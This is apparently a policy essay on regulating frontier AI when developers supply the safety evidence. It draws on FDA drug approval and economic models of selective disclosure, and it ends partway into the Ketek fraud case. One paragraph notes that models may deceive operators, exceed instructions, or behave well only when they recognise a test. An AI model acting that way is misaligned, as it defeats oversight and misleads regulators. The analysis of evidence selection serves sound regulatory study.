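# How regulators can judge frontier AI safety when the developer supplies the evidence

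## What an approval decision needs and who holds it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The handful of companies that build these models also produce most of the evidence about their safety. They run the tests, keep the records and employ many of the people who can interpret them. A government that wants to decide whether a frontier model may go on sale therefore depends on a company that wants it approved. Drug and nuclear regulators have worked under that condition for decades. In both fields, the company seeking approval (the applicant) supplies the safety evidence, and a public body whose consent the company needs (the approving authority) examines it and decides.

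### Approval regulation and the burden of proof

Proposals to license AI usually use the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call what the FDA does approval regulation and define it by two linked powers. The regulator can require a firm to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and can then use the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step.

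A regulator can have power over testing without power over release, or the reverse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded, required some developers to report test results but gave no official the power to block a release. A licence can depend on just a fee or a form, with no experiment required. Carpenter and Ezell consider the combination essential because each power strengthens the other. A regulator can dictate how a firm tests largely because the firm needs the results to win approval.

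Under approval regulation, the applicant bears the burden of proof, so a product stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing frontier models the way US authorities certify aircraft types. It describes a regime in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until the firm has shown the regulator through experiments that the product is safe.

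In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, and a toxic solvent in it killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. Amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness. If a product can be sold once the deadline passes without a refusal, a short deadline shifts part of the burden of proof back to the authority, which has to find any flaw in time.

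A power to halt a dangerous product puts the burden of proof on the government from the start. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model by emergency order. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary would first have to find that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that would require more of the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by going to a federal judge, and only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

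Senate negotiators have discussed a power closer to licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators also considered letting the Commerce Secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such requests would move some of the burden to the developer.

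An authority that lacks evidence can still refuse a licence, but it cannot easily find that a catastrophe is imminent, or persuade a judge that one is. A developer that controls the evidence and discloses little is therefore better placed when the authority must justify a halt than when the developer needs a licence.

### What a submission for a frontier model would contain

A submission is all the evidence that an applicant gives the authority. A drug company's submission contains trial results, manufacturing data and other documentation; Carpenter and Ezell describe it as massive and say the FDA bases its decision on it. No federal statute specifies what a submission for a frontier model must contain, but the harms that concern legislators give a fair idea. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, covers models that help develop a weapon of mass destruction, conduct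 a cyberattack or take harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the largest developers would also have to disclose, before each release, which risks they assessed, what they found and what they did about it. A submission that addressed those harms would need at least five parts.

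Capability tests measure what the model could do in the wrong hands, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Their results depend on elicitation, the effort spent on getting a model to show its full capability, so a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough. Safeguard tests check whether the developer's safeguards, the measures that block or limit dangerous uses, hold up under attack. These measures include training the model to refuse certain requests and adding classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

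Evidence on the model's own behaviour covers what the model does without a malicious user, including whether it deceives its operators or exceeds its instructions. Ordinary testing is weakest here because a model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Carpenter and Ezell also worry that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently once in use. They suggest studying a model's internal workings to complement testing, but leave open how much this can reveal about large models.

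The security part would show how the developer prevents theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and keeps the model inside its test environment. Monitoring plans set out what the developer will watch for after release and when it will restrict or withdraw the model. These plans are promises, and companies in medicine have a poor record of keeping similar ones. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs approved by the FDA in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

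A developer might combine these parts in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar process in which, during training, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment and the applicant would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the applicant would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results against the list.

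| Part of the submission | Who holds the data | Who has the means of testing | Who has the expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Developer (test logs, training data) | Developer; others if it grants access to the model | Developers on elicitation; governments on weapons |
| Safeguard tests | Developer (records of attacks, classifier error rates) | Developer, which alone can switch the safeguards off for comparison | Developers and outside security researchers |
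| The model's own behaviour | Developer (training records, logs of internal use) | Developer, which holds the weights | Mostly developers; some outside researchers |
| Security | Developer (access logs, incident records) | Inspectors, if they can enter the premises and systems | Widely spread, including within governments |
| Monitoring plans | Developer and the firms that deploy the model, after release | Whoever runs the servers | Shared between developers and deployers |

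The developer's advantage is greater for some kinds of evidence than for others. Many governments already have the skills to judge a developer's computer security, but an authority would struggle to judge a claim about the model's inclinations. The table assumes that the developer keeps its weights private. If it published them, outsiders could test the model, but nobody could monitor every use.

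### Dependence on data, on testing and on judgement

An authority that depends on the developer for data knows less than the developer does. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that an AI regulator might see only some of a laboratory's tests, see the original model but not a later modification, or never learn that the laboratory exists. Drug regulation has less of this problem because outsiders can easily see that a trial is under way. The FDA must grant a drug investigational status before anyone studies it in people, and hospitals and funding agencies take part. An AI developer, by contrast, can run a test on its own machines and may never record the result.

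Dependence on testing is a separate problem. In one scenario Carpenter and Ezell include, the regulator observes every test, but the tests still miss undesirable behaviour. That regulator needs to test the model with its own questions, because more disclosure would not help. Doing so requires access to the model, computing power and software for running the tests.

An approval decision also needs judgement. An authority may hold all the results, and may even have reproduced them, but still need the developer's staff to explain what they imply for the public. In medicine, researchers have measured drug damage to the liver for decades, and they can estimate how likely it is and roughly how badly it harms patients. For frontier models, the list of possible harms is itself uncertain. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, with the stress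 tests that banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices because nobody had imagined one.

Separating dependence on data, testing and judgement is useful because each remedy reduces only some of them. A completeness duty, which is a legal duty to give the regulator all material information, including unfavourable results, reduces dependence on data but does not help an authority that cannot interpret the information. An authority can reduce dependence on testing by running a confirmatory analysis (its own calculation or test to check the applicant's result) or by using a third-party evaluator (a tester or auditor that is neither the developer nor the government). Reducing dependence on judgement requires people to assess the evidence. They may be public reviewers, outside experts on an advisory committee that formally examines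 the submission, or people working for an intervenor (a person or group admitted to the proceeding to contest the applicant's evidence). A user fee, which is a charge on applicants that funds the regulator's review work, can pay the public reviewers' salaries.

Public bodies currently have little capacity to judge frontier models. The main one in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests these models. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Budgets give a rough idea of who has the computing power and researchers, though counts of chips and staff would be better measures. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, up from $600,000 for the largest training investment of 2017, and projected $1 billion for a single model by 2027. The Great American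 AI Act would give CAISI $300 million over three years. That is an average of $100 million a year, enough for about one training run at 2024 prices or a tenth of one at the projected 2027 price.

Research spending shows a similar gap. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill counts a company among the largest developers if it trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer that only just met the research test would spend ten times CAISI's proposed annual funding on research. An authority does not need to match that, since testing a model should cost far less than creating it, but it has to hire from the same pool of specialists. Close supervision of banks takes a large staff. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies in 2022.

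### Why applicants produce the evidence all the same

An authority could in principle avoid much of this by running the decisive tests itself. Drug regulators do not, and the first reason is cost. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the experiments before the decision are the main expense of approval regulation. If the state ran them, taxpayers would pay for them while the profits from the products went to the applicant.

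The applicant also knows more than the regulator. In the formal models of approval regulation that Carpenter and Ezell draw on, the firm starts with a more precise idea of its product's quality than the regulator has. The developer of an AI model knows what went into the training data and which early versions misbehaved, so it knows where to look for problems. A government tester who arrives a few weeks before release has to find this out independently or ask the developer.

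The argument from responsibility seems to me the strongest of the three, so long as the authority can check the work.

 

A firm that must prove its product is safe has to look for dangers. Carpenter and Ezell argue that firms test more than they otherwise would, and keep closer to the methods the regulator specifies, because the regulator's standard is usually higher than their own. Drug companies also have a reputation to protect, since their newest products earn the most and each one will need approval. A similar incentive seems plausible for frontier developers because they replace their models often. If the authority ran the tests instead, a developer could blame the authority for any danger the tests missed.

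### The law in December 2026

No federal law requires government consent before a frontier model is released. CAISI's work with developers is voluntary, and so is the accord on safety audits that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in June and then split it into separate bills. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident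 reports. Trahan is now rewriting it and may proceed without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her outline of 19 November would preserve stricter state laws, but she had not released the full text ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Senate talks on a power to block models had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In November Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, spoke of finding common ground in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when unpassed bills lapse, and AP found no clear consensus in early December on what a final law would contain. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, which federal legislation may override. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission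 demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and require its restriction or withdrawal, but a developer does not need the Commission's consent before release.

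## How true but selected evidence misleads a regulator

A developer can mislead a regulator without saying anything false, either by publishing its good results and withholding the bad ones, or by choosing tests that are unlikely to produce bad ones. Economists have found that whether a careful regulator can correct for either tactic depends largely on how much it knows about the testing. Regulators usually know less about tests of frontier models than about drug trials.

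### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it to a buyer. The seller "must tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth", as Kamenica and Gentzkow summarise the rule in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Even so, under the right conditions, a seller cannot hide a product's poor quality by staying silent.

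Suppose that frontier models score from 1 to 10 on a safety test, that every score is equally common, and that the authority knows each developer has a score. If all the developers stayed silent, the authority would assume the average, 5.5. Developers with a 6 or more would do better to publish. Silence would then point to a score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so developers with a 4 or 5 would publish too. The same reasoning soon brings out the 3s and 2s, and only developers with the lowest score have nothing to gain by publishing. In general, if everyone with a score up to k stays silent, the authority infers

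E(score | score ≤ k),

the average of the silent group. This is below k unless k is the lowest score, so the best of the silent developers always gains by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. It needs no duty to disclose, only a sceptical authority.

However, the authority must know that the result exists, and a developer can test a frontier model on its own machines without telling anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models are dangerous, that a test passes 10% of dangerous models and fails 5% of safe ones, and that developers publish passes and hide failures. If the authority knows that a silent developer ran the test, it can infer that the model failed, and the chance that the model is dangerous is 82%. If the authority thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, that figure falls to 31%, because the developer may have no result to publish.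 A developer whose model failed therefore benefits when the authority is unsure whether it ran the test.

Someone must also be able to verify what the developer publishes, because otherwise a developer with a bad score could claim a good one. And the authority must be able to act on its suspicion, which is much easier when the developer needs a licence than when the authority must justify a halt.

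Grossman and Milgrom's seller already knows the product's quality. A developer may not, and it can choose how hard to look.

### Choosing the test

Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must report its full outcome. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone if there were no investigation and convict the guilty 30% if the investigation were perfect.

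The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, so he designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the evidence then points to all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the judge convicts them all. She knows exactly how the investigation works and reasons correctly, yet she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone.

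The prosecutor's best possible success rate is the judge's starting belief divided by the belief at which she convicts, which is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. The same formula applies to approval. Suppose 80% of models are safe and the authority approves a model only if it is at least 95% sure the model is safe. With a perfect test, the authority would approve 80% of models. A developer could raise this to 0.8/0.95, or 84%, by designing a test that every safe model and 21% of the dangerous ones would pass. Weak elicitation is an easy way to let dangerous models pass.

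A strict standard limits the harm, since in this example no more than 5% of approved models are dangerous, however the developer designs the test. But that limit holds only if the authority knows the test's real error rates, as the judge does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. Their prosecutor also has to choose an investigation in advance and cannot hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this a fair approximation of drug trials, because sponsors submit trial designs to the FDA beforehand and register the studies publicly.

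The prosecutor gains from his investigation because the judge would otherwise acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that supplying evidence doesn't help someone who would get the decision they want without it. US developers are roughly in that position, since they can release a model without federal consent. Under the theory, they have no reason to run a test that might go badly, so those that test anyway must have other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or a wish to avoid doing harm.

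### Stopping as soon as the evidence is good enough

A real applicant does not choose one test and wait for the result. It can keep testing, look at the results as they arrive and decide when to stop. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, analyse this case with drug approval in mind. The applicant pays for the research and wants approval whether the product is good or bad. The regulator gains G from approving a good product and loses B from approving a bad one. If it had to decide at once, it would be indifferent at the probability q of a good product for which

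q × G = (1 − q) × B.

If a bad approval does 19 times as much harm as a good one does good, q is 95%.

Suppose first that the applicant can ask for approval only once and the regulator must then answer yes or no. The applicant tests until the evidence brings the regulator to exactly q, and then applies. It gives up if the results become so poor that more testing isn't worth the cost. The regulator therefore approves products that it is only just willing to approve.

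A regulator that can send the applicant back for more evidence will hold out for a higher standard than q. But applicants who must gather more evidence give up sooner, and some of the products they abandon are good. Henry and Ottaviani find that the regulator does better still if it can commit to a standard before the research starts. It should then choose a somewhat lower standard than it would otherwise hold out for, so that applicants keep going, and both sides gain. Henry and Ottaviani see a similar progression in US drug law, from the early years of voluntary review by a medical association, through the 1938 act, to the FDA's power after 1962 to set standards for every stage of testing.

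Whether society gains from a stronger regulator depends on the costs of testing and delay. If testing and delay cost nothing, a regulator that set its standard in advance would make no errors, while applicants left in control would get too many harmful products approved. If the costs are high, society can be better off with applicants in control, because a strict regulator ignores what its demands cost them. The balance is unclear for frontier models. Many tests are cheap compared with clinical trials, but a delay of a few months could take up much of the time before a newer model replaces the one under review.

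Henry and Ottaviani assume that everyone sees the results as they come in. They say the outcome would be the same if the applicant saw the results privately and could prove whatever it chose to disclose, provided that the regulator could see how long the research had lasted. A regulator that knows the duration can tell if results are missing. Carpenter and Ezell write that formal models of approval generally assume the regulator can observe perfectly whether testing took place and knows what it cost. If the regulator doesn't know how much testing took place, an applicant can keep testing until it gets a lucky result and present that result as its only one.

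### One pass out of five

The invented test from the discussion of silence shows how much luck can contribute. Again, 20% of models are dangerous, and the test misses 10% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. If each developer runs the test once and reports the result, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model which passed is dangerous:

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.78 = 2.6%.

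Out of 1,000 models, 20 dangerous ones and 760 safe ones pass.

Now suppose the developer runs five independent tests of this quality and reports only one pass, if it gets any. A dangerous model passes at least one of the five with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least one. Out of 1,000 models, the developer reports a genuine pass for about 82 dangerous ones and 800 safe ones, so a model with a reported pass has a 9.3% chance of being dangerous. A regulator that thinks it has seen the only test will calculate 2.6%. If it saw all five results, and they were one pass and four failures, it would put the chance above 99.9%.

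Weak elicitation on one test misleads a regulator slightly more than selective reporting from five tests. If the testers make so little effort to draw out a model's capabilities that the test misses half of all dangerous models, a model that passes still has an 11.6% chance of being dangerous.

| What the developer does | Chance that a dangerous model gets a pass to report | Chance of danger after a reported pass |
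|---|---|---|
| Runs one test and reports it | 10% | 2.6% |
| Runs five tests and reports one pass | 41% | 9.3% |
| Runs one test with weak elicitation | 50% | 11.6% |
| Runs five tests with weak elicitation and reports one pass | 97% | 19.5% |

With both tactics combined, the pass tells the authority almost nothing, since it started from a 20% chance of danger.

The two tactics need different remedies. A duty to report every result would reveal the four failures. It would do little about weak elicitation, because the developer has already reported its only result. To correct for weak elicitation, the regulator has to estimate the test's miss rate.

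The figures assume that the five tests err independently, but real tests of one model may miss the same problems. If a dangerous model that passed one test always passed the other four, running all five would give the developer no extra chance of a pass, and the risk would stay at 2.6%. But five honestly reported passes would then be no stronger evidence of safety than one. Real cases probably fall between these extremes, and an authority would need details of the tests to judge where.

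An authority that expects repeated attempts can demand stronger evidence. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find that whether this is needed depends on how research costs grow. If costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is necessary. If costs are fixed however many hypotheses are tested, their analysis supports methods such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Once a developer has built an automated AI evaluation, extra runs add little cost, so a correction seems appropriate. To keep the overall miss rate near 10% over five attempts, the authority would require each test to miss no more than 2% of dangerous models. It can make that adjustment only if it knows or can guess the number of attempts.

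Formal work on persuasion mostly leaves out audiences who don't know that the evidence was selected. The analyses that Little (2023) surveys concern people who understand the speaker's strategy and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A regulator that mistakes the best of five results for the only result does worse than they do, so the theory may understate the harm. Researchers have measured how much sponsors' selection distorts the evidence in practice, but mainly for drugs.

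### When a bad product is worth submitting

The chance of danger also depends on who applies. The share of dangerous models, held fixed at 20% so far, may rise if an easy test attracts applicants who know their products are bad.

Suppose that testing costs an applicant c, that approval is worth b, and that a bad product wins approval with probability α. An applicant that knows its product is bad expects to make αb − c. It stays away only if this is not positive, which means

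α ≤ c / b.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) shows that if a regulator announces its rule in advance and knows nothing about how many applicants are bad, its false-approval rate must be no higher than the cost of testing divided by the gain from approval.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of a $10 million trial that leads to the approval of 5% of the ineffective drugs tested. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug does not work expects to lose $5 million by testing it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to make $40 million. Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one and the trial detects 80% of the effective ones. If all the companies test their drugs, 56% of the approved drugs do not work, even though the trial's error rate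 for ineffective drugs is still 5%.

Bates and colleagues then apply the condition to simplified versions of the FDA's rules, with trial costs of $50 million. If the FDA requires two successful trials, a placebo has about a 0.06% chance of approval, and testing one would lose money on average unless approval were worth more than $80 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the chance rises to 4.9%, and a company could expect to make $444 million by testing a placebo for a $10 billion market. This rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another did not. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) estimates that for an average late-stage trial, a false-approval rate of around 15% would still deter bad applicants. Bates and colleagues reach a more worrying view because they look at cheap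 trials and very profitable drugs.

AI evaluations could be cheaper still. Suppose a clinical trial costs $100 million, an evaluation of an AI model costs $1 million, and approval is worth $1 billion in both cases. To deter bad applicants, the trial can wrongly approve up to 10% of bad products, but the evaluation can wrongly approve only up to 0.1%. With the invented test, which misses 10% of dangerous models, a developer that knew its model was dangerous would expect to make $99 million by applying. If it could run the test five times for $5 million and report only one pass, it would expect to make about $405 million.

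The authority could require passes on three independent tests. A dangerous model would pass all three only once in 1,000 attempts, so its developer would spend $3 million for an expected return of $1 million. But 14% of safe models would fail at least one test, and if the tests all missed the same dangers, they would no longer deter the developer. The authority could also make applying more expensive, for example by charging a fee. Tetenov shows that in one special case a fee alone can screen out bad products. If good products earn more than bad ones and the regulator charges exactly what a bad product would earn, only the developers of good products will pay.

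Bates and colleagues propose capping an applicant's profit according to the strength of its evidence. The regulator would set the caps so that the expected profit from a bad product was no more than the cost of the test. They prove that only a rule of this kind protects a regulator against the worst case when it has no idea how many applicants are bad. The FDA does not cap profits, and none of the US frontier-model bills described so far would do so. A regulator might get some of the same effect by limiting sales at first and raising the limit as evidence accumulated.

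Once a developer has trained a frontier model, it has spent that money whether or not it applies, so only the cost of testing and applying counts toward the condition. Training costs do limit the number of applicants, though. Tetenov's strict rule suits a regulator that faces an almost unlimited supply of bad proposals, and he shows that a regulator that expects some good ones should be more lenient. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, 0.1% is probably stricter than a regulator needs. The comparison still suggests that cheap evaluations do little by themselves to keep bad applicants away.

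Other things may deter developers from submitting bad models. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation, insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs and further checks by the regulator. If a developer expects to lose an amount l after a bad model wins approval, the condition for deterrence becomes α(b − l) ≤ c. For the $1 million evaluation with a 10% miss rate, l would have to be at least $990 million, nearly the whole value of approval. Damage to the developer's reputation could account for part of this loss. Liability is a less dependable deterrent for the worst harms, since a catastrophe could cost more than the developer is able to pay.

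The condition in its simple form also doesn't cover a developer that is unsure about its own model. Tetenov finds that the rule can still work for such applicants, but it may fail when success pays far more than a modest result. In one of his examples, an applicant believes its product is 90% likely to be harmful but still expects to profit from testing, because the unlikely good outcome would pay so well. The regulator expects a loss. The possible rewards for a leading AI model may be similarly lopsided. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will apply at almost any c, and only a test that finds the danger will stop it.

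## How drug regulators check trials run by the sponsor

Drug companies design, pay for and run (or "sponsor") most of the trials used to decide whether their own products go on sale. The FDA accepts this, but it intervenes at several points between the first human test and the final decision. These checks make it hard for a sponsor to hide a failed trial or change what a trial was meant to test after seeing the results. They are less effective against invented data, and they do not guarantee that the FDA will act on what it finds.

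### One application from permission to decision

Before a company can test a new antidepressant in people, it must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the first human trial. The trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA orders the company to wait. The FDA therefore knows about the trial before the company has any results from it to hide.

The first trials of a drug test safety and dosage in small groups, and later ones test whether it works. Before the large trials, the company usually discusses its protocol (the written plan for a trial) with the FDA and can ask for a written agreement on the design. The protocol names a primary endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeded. For an antidepressant, this might be the share of patients whose score on a depression scale has fallen by at least half after eight weeks. Turner, Matthews and colleagues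 (2008) explain in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* that the protocol must also set out in advance exactly how the company will collect and analyse the data.

Fixing the endpoint in advance stops the company from picking a lucky result. If a trial of a useless drug measured ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success would be 40%. Naming a single endpoint beforehand keeps that chance at 5%.

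The company then runs the trial, often through a contract research organisation, a firm that manages trials for a fee. According to figures cited in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, and industry funds about 70% of trials. Doctors at hospitals and clinics recruit the patients and record what happens to them. In a double-blind trial, neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug, so their hopes for it cannot easily affect how they rate its effects.

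For an antidepressant, the FDA recommends three to five controlled trials. When the company applies for approval, it must report the results from its planned methods, favourable or not. It also submits raw data on individual patients, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. Turner and colleagues add that the FDA draws up a table of all the trials registered with it, so a reviewer can see if one is missing from the application.

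With patient-level data, the regulator's statisticians can test the choices behind the company's figures. Suppose 100 patients start taking a drug, 40 improve and 20 drop out because it isn't helping them. Counting only the patients who finished raises the improvement rate from 40% to 50%. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes a review of antidepressant trials in which most published analyses left out the dropouts, while the analyses companies were legally required to give regulators included them. The statisticians can also check how the company labeled harms. In some antidepressant trials, companies recorded suicidal thoughts and even suicide attempts as "emotional lability" or counted the patients as dropouts. This wouldn't show in a summary table, but a reviewer with the individual records might notice it.

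The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has traditionally relied on the sponsor's analyses rather than routinely running its own on patient-level data. Companies submit long study reports with tables and conclusions, and EMA assessors ask for further analyses when something looks doubtful. In 2022 the EMA began a pilot, planned to cover about ten applications, in which companies could volunteer their raw data so that the agency could find out what analysing it would add. Without the data, an assessor who objects to how a company treated patients who dropped out must ask the company to redo the analysis.

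Even the best re-analysis depends on the records describing real patients, so FDA inspectors visit some of the clinics and compare the submitted data with medical charts, consent forms and laboratory reports. They can also inspect the company. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a paper on what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, describes the agency as able to examine companies' data, processes and systems at will.

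Finally, FDA doctors, statisticians and other specialists review the application in writing, sometimes with advice from an outside committee, and senior officials decide whether to approve the drug. Fees from drug companies pay for much of this work. For most entirely new drugs, the FDA aims to finish within ten months of accepting the application for review. If the evidence falls short, the FDA can send the company a list of deficiencies and wait for more evidence, like the regulator in Henry and Ottaviani's model that insists on a higher standard.

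### How much sponsorship changes the results

Sponsored trials tend to favour the sponsor's product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., Cochrane, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The evidence on harms was too limited to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

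Poor trial methods did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were no worse than others at assigning patients randomly or following them up, and they were more often properly blinded. However, their conclusions matched their results less often. A regulator that checked only whether each trial was well run would have missed the gap.

The Cochrane comparison cannot prove that sponsorship caused the favourable results, because companies may invest in better drugs or test them against weaker competitors. Oostrom found evidence of both in psychiatric research, so she compared trials that tested the same pairs of drugs but had different funders.

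Several groups tested Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer was a sponsor. It was also 43% more likely to show a statistically significant benefit.

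Oostrom found that differences in dosage, trial length, patients' age and other recorded features explained about 4% of the effect, but the estimate is imprecise and the true share could be as high as 45%. Unpublished trials seemed to explain far more. When she added the ones she could find, the effect shrank by 20%. She had results for only 23% of the relevant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, and she estimated that including the rest would shrink the effect by about 50% or about 90%, depending on her assumptions about them.

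If the higher figure is right, most of the bias Oostrom measured comes from trials that readers never see, and a regulator that receives every trial largely avoids it. The rest may come from unrecorded design choices or manipulated data. Her sample is also mostly trials published after the drugs were approved, when companies were competing for prescriptions, so it is only indirect evidence of what the FDA saw before deciding. She calculates that properly discounting sponsored results would be associated with about 10% fewer approvals of psychiatric drugs, but the figure would be lower if regulators already allow for the sponsor's influence.

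### What the FDA knew and journal readers did not

Turner, a former FDA medical reviewer, and his colleagues compared what the FDA saw with what journal readers saw. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that the agency later approved, then searched the medical journals for each trial. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable. It usually judged a trial questionable because the drug missed the primary endpoint but succeeded on several others.

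| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 48 positive trials out of 51 (94%). The FDA's reviewers knew that only 38 out of 74 (51%) were positive. Some of the difference came from the 23 unpublished trials, and some came from 11 trials with failed or doubtful results that were published as successes. None of those 11 had shown a significant benefit on the primary endpoint in its protocol. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable finding.

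Journal articles also exaggerated the drugs' average benefit over placebo by about a third. Turner and colleagues found a benefit of 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, on a scale where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The FDA avoided these distortions because it knew which trials existed and which endpoint the sponsor had committed to use in each. In the previous section's hypothetical example, the regulator that saw all five test results had the same advantage.

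The FDA had the complete files, including the failed trials, and still approved the drugs. A single trial can fail even if the drug works, and all 12 drugs beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled their trials, though the benefits were modest. Doctors prescribed the drugs based on published literature that made them look much more effective. The files don't show whether companies withheld the unpublished trials or journals rejected them. The comparison between the files and the literature covers only benefits, so it cannot show that the FDA was equally well informed about harm. It also cannot reveal any bias that the companies built into the trials themselves, because that bias would affect the FDA's figures too.

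Journals have since reported trials more accurately. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones, and they exaggerated the drugs' benefit half as much as before. By then, the rules on registering trials and reporting results were stricter.

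For vilazodone, one of the four drugs, the FDA had seven trials, two positive and five negative. Journals published only the two positive ones. Three of the negative trials had tested only doses below the 40 milligrams that succeeded, so they did not prove that the drug was useless. The FDA could take that into account, but someone relying on journals would still not have known about the negative trials.

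### The fraud in Ketek study 3014

The antibiotic telithromycin, sold as Ketek, was a harder test of the FDA's checks. According to BioCentury's *Political science* (2006), the agency's outside advisers recommended in April 2001 against approving the drug unless its maker, Aventis, showed in a large trial that it was safe. Europe approved it that July. To seek FDA approval, Aventis ran study 3014, an unblinded trial that compared Ketek with an established antibiotic in more than 24,000 patients with respiratory infections at ordinary medical practices.

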